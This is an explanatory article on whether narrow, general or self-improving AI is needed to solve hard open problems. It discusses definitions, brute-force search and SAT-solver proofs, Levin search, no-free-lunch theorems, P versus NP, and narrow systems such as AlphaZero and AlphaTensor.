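# Whether general or self-improving AI is needed to solve hard open problems

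## What do "narrow", "general" and "self-improving" mean, and when is a problem hard?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Others, such as the language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, do many unrelated jobs. Both kinds have solved hard open problems, meaning well-known problems that had resisted sustained expert effort. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, solved protein structure prediction in 2020. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

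These successes add to a dispute about what kind of AI the remaining problems require. Some people expect that only general or self-improving AI will solve the hardest questions in mathematics and science, while others think systems built for one domain will be enough. The answer also matters outside research, because if narrow tools can produce the proofs and medicines, a society worried about the risks of general AI could have them without it.

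Much of the disagreement turns on words. "General" and "self-improving" each cover several different things, and so does "needed".

### Models, agents and verifiers

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and then produces new text piece by piece. During training, an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Training compute is the computation used to build the model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it on a problem. Inference compute can vary widely, because a model can answer at once or first work through long chains of intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from more inference compute and from further training after the initial stage,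 whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models, more data and more initial training.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a language model that runs in a loop, rather than one that answers once and stops. The agent reads files or the output of tools, chooses an action, observes the result and continues until it meets a stopping condition.

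They also distinguish two ways of grading an answer. A verifier reliably determines whether a proposed solution is correct, while a judge, such as a second language model prompted for its opinion, is not guaranteed to be reliable. The best-known verifier in mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), dates the project to 2013. By 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze was asking its users to check a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Experts must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they had in mind, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of Alpöge's announcement.

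### Degrees of generality

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one domain, which cannot do useful work outside it. A general model is a single model that handles many unrelated kinds of task. The difference is one of degree, as AlphaFold and its successor show. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. It gives AlphaFold the top rating for performance but classes it as narrow, because it did a single task better than the world's leading scientists. AlphaFold 3 covers many classes of biological molecule, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as general-purpose AI because such models adapt to a variety of tasks. By the definition above, AlphaFold 3 is still narrow, though less so than the original, because it cannot do unrelated tasks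 such as drafting a contract or proving a theorem.

General models also differ in how general they are. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), scored models across ten areas of human cognition against the standard of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its later model GPT-5 scored 57%. Scores were uneven across the areas, high for knowledge but very low for storing long-term memories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), prefer five grades of generality to a two-way split. The top grade covers every cognitive task that humans can do.

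Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans across most or all intellectual work, but writers set the bar at different levels. For Morris and colleagues, "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "expert" AGI performs at least as well as the top tenth. OpenAI's charter, which they discuss, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A person who thinks a cure for cancer "needs AGI" may therefore mean AI that is competent in every field or something much stronger.

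Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most or all intellectual work. The chess program Stockfish outplays every human but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

Finally, a hybrid system joins a general model to a domain-specific search procedure, tool or verifier. For example, Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked its 17 million lines. Such systems make it harder to tell what a model can do by itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and accepts the awkward consequence that a model then seems to grow more intelligent when it is given better tools.

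### Four things called self-improvement

In the broadest sense, self-improvement is any process in which an AI system's output makes that system or its successor more capable. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use similar terms for very different ambitions. At least four of these ambitions need to be distinguished.

In *self-play*, a program plays against itself and learns from its mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, learned this way (Hassabis's 2024 Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*). The program gets better at the game, but it doesn't change the learning method its designers gave it.

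A model can improve by training on its own checked answers. It attempts many problems, a verifier discards the wrong attempts, and developers train the model on the rest. Chen and colleagues find that this self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot.

*Writing code and running experiments for a successor.* Here the AI does part of the work of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But people had set the goal and the measure of success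 beforehand, and Anthropic reports that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them.

In *a loop that runs without people*, an AI system designs and trains its successor, the successor does the same, and so on. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case and adds, "We are not there yet."

Recursive self-improvement, in the sense that matters for the dispute, requires that each gain make the next one easier to get, with little human work in between. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes it by what is improved, which must include the mechanism that produces later improvements. A program can optimise itself for years within a fixed method and still run into diminishing returns. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, calls this the weak form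 and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. But people are starting to use the term more loosely. After OpenAI released two publications on the subject, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

An AI system can be general or self-improving without being both. AlphaGo, for example, improved itself but stayed narrow. A language model is still general once its weights are fixed and it no longer improves. So even if a problem needs one of these properties, it may not need the other.

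### Necessary, sufficient or cheapest

The dispute mixes three claims about general or self-improving AI. The first is that it is *necessary*, meaning that a given problem will stay unsolved without it. The second is that it is *sufficient*, meaning that the solution will follow once somebody builds it. The third is only that it is the *cheapest or fastest way* to a solution that other methods could also reach.

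General AI is not strictly necessary for a large class of problems, because brute-force search could solve them given unlimited time. Brute-force search tries candidates one after another with little or no guidance about which are promising. For example, a computer with no intelligence could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and eventually reach any proof that exists. The claim worth arguing about is that general AI is necessary given the computing power, money and time that anyone could realistically have.

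Evidence for one of the claims often has no bearing on the others. If a narrow system solves a problem, general AI was not necessary for that problem, but a general model might also have solved it at the same cost or less. A solution by a general model is evidence of sufficiency only for the whole arrangement that produced it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a general model, an expert mathematician and a verifier were together enough. A narrow theorem-proving program might also have found a proof, and the fact that none did is weak evidence against this if few people were trying.

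A person can consistently believe that general AI is the cheapest way to solve most problems but isn't necessary for any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be extravagant for a single theorem, but the same model also writes software and answers letters, and once it exists, applying it to another problem costs only the inference compute.

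### What makes a problem hard

Hassabis says a problem is suitable for AI if it has a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise against, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A massive space favours AI because people and brute-force search cannot cover it, which leaves room for guided search, in which a learned or hand-written rule chooses which candidates to try first. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, and AlphaGo only had to examine a tiny fraction of them.

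The number of candidates is thus only one source of difficulty, and the existence of a verifier may matter more. A verifier lets a system try a million wrong answers and still recognize the right one, which might otherwise go unnoticed among other plausible answers. Data also matters, because a system that learns where to search needs examples to learn from. AlphaFold drew on some 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Some problems also need new experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells, machines or patients involved. Anthropic, which expects a great deal from AI, concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

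Finally, a problem can be hard because nobody has fully stated it. The AI textbook at artint.info gives the example of a delivery robot told to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The robot could satisfy that instruction by taking everything in the building there. People fill in the unstated assumptions without noticing, but a search procedure has only the written objective.

The Riemann hypothesis is at the opposite extreme because it is stated exactly. Prime numbers are the whole numbers above one that are divisible only by themselves and one. There are 25 up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. The hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. If this is true, the formula's estimate of the nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion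 may be off by about a million at most.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of what is now called the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to almost all complex numbers *s*, which can be pictured as points on a plane. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on one vertical line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), a digest of press coverage. But there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one cannot prove the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had already written out the hypothesis in Lean in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which gave any later proof a precise statement to establish.

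| Problem | Candidates | Verifier | Data | New experiments | Fully stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a long chess game | Far more lines of play than a computer could list | The rules settle who won; proving that a move was the best one is much harder | Unlimited, through self-play | None | Yes |
| Predicting a protein's structure | About 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein | Laboratory measurement, which can take years | About 170,000 known structures when AlphaFold's developers began | Few, because biologists had already done decades of them | Yes |
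| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | An endless supply of possible proofs | Lean | The existing body of mathematics | None | Yes |
| Curing cancer | Vast numbers of molecules, doses and combinations | Trials in patients, over years | Large but patchy | Many, and slow | No: cancer is many diseases, and "cure" needs a definition |

Success on one of these problems is weak evidence that a system will succeed on another. For example, a system that can propose and check a million proofs in a week has no comparable way to test a million treatments.

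### The main positions

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave it the mission of solving "the problem of intelligence" and then using AI "to solve everything else", as quoted by the Academy of Achievement. Many who think general AI must come first would describe their view in much the same way. Others expect the hardest problems to remain unsolved until AI can recursively improve itself, because they doubt that human researchers can build a capable enough system by themselves. Defenders of narrow AI hold that specialised systems, given good data and a verifier, can solve the problems society most wants solved. A more modest view is that general models are not strictly necessary but will usually solve these problems sooner and at lower cost. Some scientists think that the pace of progress in fields such as medicine depends mainly on experiments and data, whichever kind of AI is used.

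## How far can brute-force search go?

For most hard open problems, brute-force search would take far longer than the age of the universe, because the possibilities multiply at every step. If a search offers *b* choices at each step and a solution takes *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* paths to examine.

### Combinatorial growth

A puzzle with 30 choices at each of 40 steps has 30^40, or about 10^59, possible paths. A machine that tested 10^18 paths a second would need about 4 × 10^33 years to try them all. Faster hardware helps little. In one year, this machine could try every path in a 17-step version of the puzzle, and a machine a thousand times faster could do the same for a 19-step version.

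Cutting the number of choices helps far more. If a rule narrows the 30 choices at each step to 3, about 1.2 × 10^19 paths remain, and the original machine covers them in about 12 seconds. A person may write such a rule, or a system may learn it, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. But the rule must hardly ever discard the right choice. If only one path leads to the solution and the rule keeps the correct choice 95% of the time at each step, it keeps all 40 correct choices only about 13% of the time.

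*Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) considers how to place as many points as possible in a cubic grid so that no three lie on a line. Plain exhaustive search visited about 3.8 million arrangements for a grid with three points along each edge, and took 13.2 billion steps for a grid with four. With five, it was estimated to take about 88 days on one processor core. A SAT solver, which uses logical deduction to discard whole groups of cases at once, solved the same case in minutes.

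When the search space is small enough, plain enumeration can find things nobody would have thought of. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls looking for the simplest axiom from which all the rules of Boolean logic follow. The simplest known at the time involved nine operations, and a systematic enumeration found one with six.

### The four colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border differ. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could colour them all. Appel and Haken, who proved the theorem in 1976, first had to reduce the problem to a finite list of cases.

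They followed a plan that goes back to Alfred Kempe's failed proof of 1879. If some maps need five colours, there must be a smallest such map. The plan is to find a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, that is "unavoidable", meaning that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. Each configuration must also be "reducible", meaning that if a map that needs five colours contains it, there is a smaller map that also needs five colours. The smallest map would then imply a smaller one, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

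To build the list, Appel and Haken gave each country a charge of 6 − *k*, where *k* is the number of its neighbours. The charges on a map of the relevant kind always add up to 12. They then moved charge between countries by fixed rules that left the total unchanged, so some country must end up with positive charge. Only a finite number of local arrangements allow this, and they form an unavoidable list.

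A computer had to test whether the configurations were reducible. The computing time grew exponentially, by a factor of about four for each additional country in the ring around a configuration. Testing a thousand configurations with rings of 18 countries would have taken more than 11 years. Appel and Haken spent much of the next four years adjusting their rules until no ring had more than 14 countries, which made the task small enough for brute force. The finished proof used 1,482 configurations and took 1,200 hours on three computers, as well as an analysis of some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

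Some mathematicians doubted the result, partly because they could not check the computer's work by hand. In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) were more worried about the part that people were supposed to check, because they knew of nobody who had independently checked all of it. Their own proof needed 633 configurations, and a workstation could verify the reductions in about three hours. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger theorem that involved more than 2^100 local neighbourhoods, or about 10^30. The program analysed these in groups and finished in a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. Every correct proof of the four colour theorem so far has used a computer.

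The Robbins conjecture required a different kind of search, through chains of equations. Herbert Robbins conjectured that all the rules of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follow from three short equations, but neither he nor the logician Alfred Tarski could prove it. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found the missing step after about eight days on one processor. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, calls this the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove.

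EQP relied on human guidance as well as brute force. It derived new equations by matching old ones against each other, and two fairly short expressions could match in 1,044,569 ways. A hand-written rule cut these to 139, though it meant EQP could in theory miss a proof that existed. Steve Winker had also already shown that proving a simpler condition would be enough. Still, EQP was a narrow system that did not learn, so general AI was plainly unnecessary for solving this hard open problem.

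### How a SAT solver splits and prunes cases

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet all of them. If no such values exist, it can produce a proof of that.

The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

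They gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple then adds two conditions, called clauses, which require at least one of its numbers to be red and at least one to be blue. The solver guesses a colour for one number and works out what follows, which can settle the colours of many others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue as well, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple.

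The deductions may eventually force some number to be both red and blue. The solver then traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination of guesses, so it can skip every other colouring that contains it. Most of the reduction in search comes from these learned clauses.

Symmetry reduces the search further. Any valid colouring remains valid if red and blue change places, so the solver can fix the colour of one number in advance and halve the work. With five interchangeable colours, symmetry reduces the work by a factor of 120.

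For very hard problems, Heule and others use cube-and-conquer. A first program tries guesses, measures how much each would simplify the problem, and uses the most helpful ones to split it into separate parts. A second program solves each part by learning clauses. Heule and colleagues split the triples problem into a million parts, which 800 cores finished in about two days. With their own splitting rule, the computation took 35,000 CPU hours, and they estimated that the standard rule would have needed 300,000.

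The result also shows why valid colourings stop at 7,824. Once the solver has fixed one number's colour, every valid colouring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue.

Anyone can check a valid colouring in a second, but confirming that none exists is harder. The solver therefore logs each clause it derives, and a separate program, the checker, verifies the log. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) points out that users then have to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the solver. The log for the triples problem was almost 200 terabytes.

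*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) applied the same method to the century-old question of how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours without giving *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* all the same colour. The answer is 160. Standard tools had no realistic chance of solving the problem, and early versions of the method would have taken many decades of computing. A better splitting rule reduced this to just over 14 CPU years. The log filled two petabytes, and checking it took another 36 CPU years.

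Keller's conjecture, from 1930, is that if identical cubes fill a space without gaps, two of them must share a complete face. Mathematicians had proved it for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight and above, leaving only seven unresolved. Others had reduced that case to whether a finite network contains 128 points that are all linked to each other. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues, 2019) showed that it does not, so the conjecture is true in seven dimensions. General-purpose methods for exploiting symmetry would have needed a few CPU years for the smallest version of the network. Working out the symmetries of this particular problem cut that to 43 CPU hours.

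SAT solvers are still settling open questions. One was whether people can always divide goods that cannot be split, such as a car and a piano, in a way that is "envy-free up to any good", or EFX. A division is EFX if anyone who envies another person's share would stop envying it after the removal of any single item. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) used a SAT solver to show that such a division always exists for three people and seven goods. With eight goods, the solver unexpectedly found a set of preferences for which no EFX division exists.

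| Problem | Candidates to try one by one | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2^7,825 colourings, about 10^2,355 | 35,000 CPU hours (4 years) |
| Schur number five | 5^161 colourings, about 10^112 | Over 14 CPU years |
| Keller's conjecture in seven dimensions (smallest network) | 3^896 sets of points, about 10^427 | 43 CPU hours |
| EFX with three people and seven goods | At least 10^35 possible sets of preferences for each person | About 30 hours |

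The number of candidates is a poor guide to how long a problem takes to solve. Keller's conjecture had vastly more candidates than Schur number five but took a tiny fraction of the time. The number of cases that one contradiction can eliminate matters more. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), SAT solvers do best on conjectures with simple conditions and an enormous search space, and are less suited to those that need complicated calculation.

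Even so, exponential growth soon becomes a problem again. The sixth Schur number is at least 536, so to find its exact value a solver would have to rule out every six-colouring of at least 537 numbers, and 537 numbers can be six-coloured in about 10^418 ways.

People often complain that nobody learns anything from such proofs. Heule and colleagues describe theirs as a heap of random information from a human point of view, and do not know whether a readable proof exists. But Akrami and colleagues studied the solver's counterexample, found a simpler one with a symmetrical structure, and wrote proofs that a person can check by hand.

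### Statements about infinitely many objects

Checking cases can refute a statement about infinitely many objects by finding one exception, but it can prove the statement only if someone first shows that a finite number of cases covers everything. Appel and Haken did this for the four color theorem, and other mathematicians did it for Keller's conjecture.

Nobody had found such a reduction for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists checks of the zeta function's zeros, from 15 in 1903 to ten trillion in 2004. Many of the later checks left some doubt about rounding errors. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020) removed that doubt by tracking the possible error in every calculation.

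An exception could still have existed among larger numbers. Some patterns among the primes fail only at enormous numbers. The standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below *x* slightly overestimates the count for every large *x* anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes underestimate it. The smallest known case is near 10^316, far beyond any list of primes.

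A proof is finite, however, even when its subject is infinite, so a computer could search through possible proofs instead of checking zeros. But even if each of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had only two options, the number of candidates would have more than five million digits. A much shorter proof may exist, but it would have to be shorter by a huge factor for blind search to find it.

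### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published an algorithm that is, in one sense, almost the best possible for any problem whose answers can be checked quickly. It runs every possible computer program at once and checks their outputs. A program *l* bits long gets a 2^−*l* share of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. The algorithm stops at the first answer that passes.

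*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a bound on the running time of Levin search. If some program of length *l* solves the problem in time *t*, including the time to check the answer, Levin search takes at most 2^*l* × *t*. The factor 2^*l* depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Computer scientists who study how running time grows usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard no program is much faster than Levin search.

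In practice, the constant factor in Levin search's time bound is far too large. If a 100-bit program, which is shorter than most English sentences, solves a problem in one second, the bound is about 4 × 10^22 years.

Hutter found a way to replace the multiplying factor with 5. Hutter's algorithm takes an exact description of a problem and divides its time among three tasks. It spends 10% listing mathematical proofs, looking for any which show that some program solves the problem within a stated time. Another 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the case at hand. With the remaining 80% it runs the program that has the lowest limit so far. The total running time is at most

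5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

where *x* is the input, *t*(*x*) is the proven time limit of any program that solves the problem, and *c* and *d* are constants that depend on that program.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows needs about 2*n*³ steps. If an undiscovered method needed only about *n*² log *n* steps and could be proved correct, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long as that method for large enough tables, even if no person ever found it. Hutter's algorithm also works for problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, because it relies on proofs that a program is correct.

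But the search time has only moved into the constants. The algorithm must check all shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs, so *c* doubles with every extra bit in that proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, *c* is more than 10^300. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous". Curing cancer is also a poorly specified problem, and Hutter says the theorem is no help with those.

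Brute-force search makes general AI unnecessary in principle for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Levin's algorithm, a simple program with no knowledge of any subject, runs every possible program and checks the outputs. It takes at most a constant factor longer than any AI system, because that system is one of the programs it runs. But the factor doubles with each bit of the system's length, and the weights of a large language model may take up trillions of bits, so the factor would be 2 raised to the power of trillions.

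Levin search does not refute the claim that general AI is necessary in practice. It is slow because it uses only length to decide which programs to try first. Knowledge of the subject improves the order. If a mathematician or an AI system can suggest the right proof once in a million attempts, a verifier will find it after about a million checks, however many possible proofs there are. The practical dispute is therefore about where good enough suggestions can come from. EQP generated them with hand-written rules, and narrow systems can learn to make them from data in one field. Evidence is needed to determine whether the hardest problems require suggestions that only a general model could make, since theorems about search cannot settle this.

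### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some writers have tried to settle the question with theorems. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems. These show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates.

Suppose, for example, that there are three boxes and each may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a person opens first, it contains a prize in four of the eight. Whatever they find, the next box contains a prize in half of the remaining arrangements, so no order of opening the boxes is better than another.

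The theorems don't show that a general problem-solver is impossible, or that a specialised system must always win in its own field. In nearly all of the possible assignments, the scores are random noise. But the problems people care about have regularities, and one method could exploit these across many fields and do better than blind search in all of them. The theorems also assume that a method learns about a candidate only by testing it, but a SAT solver can use the conditions themselves to rule out candidates it has never tested.

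The theorems do imply that good guidance always depends on some assumption about the problem. Wolfram trained small neural networks on part of a smooth wave and had them continue it. They mostly failed, and the shape of the continuation depended on the mathematical function the network was built from. A network trained on many kinds of wave would have done better, because it would have learned the right assumption from its data. The theorems also apply to a general model, but its broad training gives it assumptions that may be useful in many fields.

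### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same.

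Finding a proof of limited length is an NP problem. If P equalled NP, some fast method could find any reasonably short proof, and insight might lose most of its advantage over mechanical search. Heule and colleagues note that every NP problem can be translated into a SAT problem, so a fast method for SAT would be enough. If P equalled NP, Levin search would already be a fast method for finding solutions where they exist, although its constant factor could still be too large for it to be useful.

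Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. The 2026 proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic version of the question, does not settle the original. If P and NP do differ, no algorithm can solve every NP problem quickly, and this limit would apply to a superintelligence as much as to EQP. But it would concern only the hardest cases as problems grow indefinitely. SAT solvers handle many formulas with thousands of variables, though no known method is fast for all of them. A single theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis is just one case, so P versus NP has no bearing on how hard it was to prove.

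### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram argues on different grounds that no AI will ever solve all of science. He treats every natural process as a computation. Some processes have shortcuts. Astronomers, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. Others are *computationally irreducible*, meaning the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, an unproven hypothesis, is that an AI's computations are no more sophisticated than those of the systems it studies. If it is true, an AI cannot always find a shortcut to predict what those systems will do.

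Wolfram tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple rule. A neural network with about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples of the automaton's behaviour, continued the simple patterns correctly but usually got the details of complicated ones wrong. This network's failure to find a shortcut does not show that none exists.

The main reply is that, as Wolfram grants, even an irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that can be predicted with little computation. Science has always worked in these pockets, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more of them. So the argument rules out solving everything but leaves open how many of the problems people care about have shortcuts. Protein structure prediction has one, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without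 simulating the immense number of small movements by which it folds. The argument also doesn't favour one kind of AI, because irreducibility limits narrow systems, general models and people alike.

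## Which hard problems have narrow systems solved?

EQP and the SAT solvers searched using rules that people had written. Other narrow systems use examples to learn where to search, and they have succeeded on hard problems in board games, mathematics, biology and weather forecasting.

### AlphaZero

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that researchers never found a workable formula for judging a position in Go, so programs had to learn one. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used self-play alone, and in 2017 AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

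AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, then plays out many possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

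where *Q* is the average result so far after that move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often it has tried all the moves from that position together, and *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1. A move with an average result of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 60 tries scores about 0.55. A move with an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.4 and only 10 tries scores about 0.76, so the search looks at that one next. As tries accumulate, the results count for more and the network's first guess for less.

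At the start the network's weights are random. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself and chooses every move by search. When a game ends, the rules give the result, *z*. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *π* is the share of tries that the search gave each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The first term brings the predicted result closer to the real one, and the second makes the network's probabilities resemble the search's choices. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's guesses. The network therefore learns to guess immediately what had previously taken a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

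In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, which used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train its networks. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

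Critics thought the settings of the first match handicapped Stockfish, but in 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match that AlphaZero won by 155 games to 6. Two years later, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions and kept its fast search. This combination, which is also a narrow system, has dominated computer chess since then.

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. That description fits the learning method better than the networks it produced. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

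### AlphaTensor

DeepMind next took the problem of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible, and turned it into a game that a descendant of AlphaZero could play. The schoolbook method uses eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Nobody yet knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices.

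For 2×2 matrices, the game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) uses a 4×4×4 cube of zeros and ones to record which products the answer needs. If the two inputs have entries *a*₁ to *a*₄ and *b*₁ to *b*₄, and the answer has entries *c*₁ to *c*₄, then a 1 at position (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₁) means that *a*₁ × *b*₁ is part of *c*₁.

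Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of *a* entries, a combination of *b* entries, and the parts of the answer that will receive their product. One of Strassen's seven multiplications is (*a*₁ + *a*₄) × (*b*₁ + *b*₄), which goes into *c*₁ and *c*₄. The game subtracts each move's contribution from the cube, and the player tries to reach a cube of zeros in as few moves as possible. In symbols, a game of *R* moves writes the cube *T* as a sum of *R* terms:

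*T* = Σ *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w*

Here *u*, *v* and *w* are the three lists of numbers the player chooses in a move, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Reaching zero proves the method correct, so the game has a built-in verifier.

AlphaTensor's game has more than 10^12 possible moves at each turn, compared with a few hundred in Go, so its network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all. The researchers also gave it 5 million practice cubes, each made by adding up random moves. This is an easy way to produce a cube with a known solution, while breaking a given cube into few moves is very hard. Training took a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 copies of the program playing games.

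AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it only matched Strassen's 49, but it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. It cannot show that these counts are the lowest possible, as a SAT solver sometimes can by ruling out every alternative. It could also miss better methods, because the researchers restricted it in advance to a fixed set of coefficients, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

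AlphaTensor found efficient ways to multiply small skew-symmetric matrices, a special type of matrix, by a list of numbers. The researchers noticed a pattern in these solutions and proved that it works for matrices of every size, using about half as many multiplications as earlier methods.

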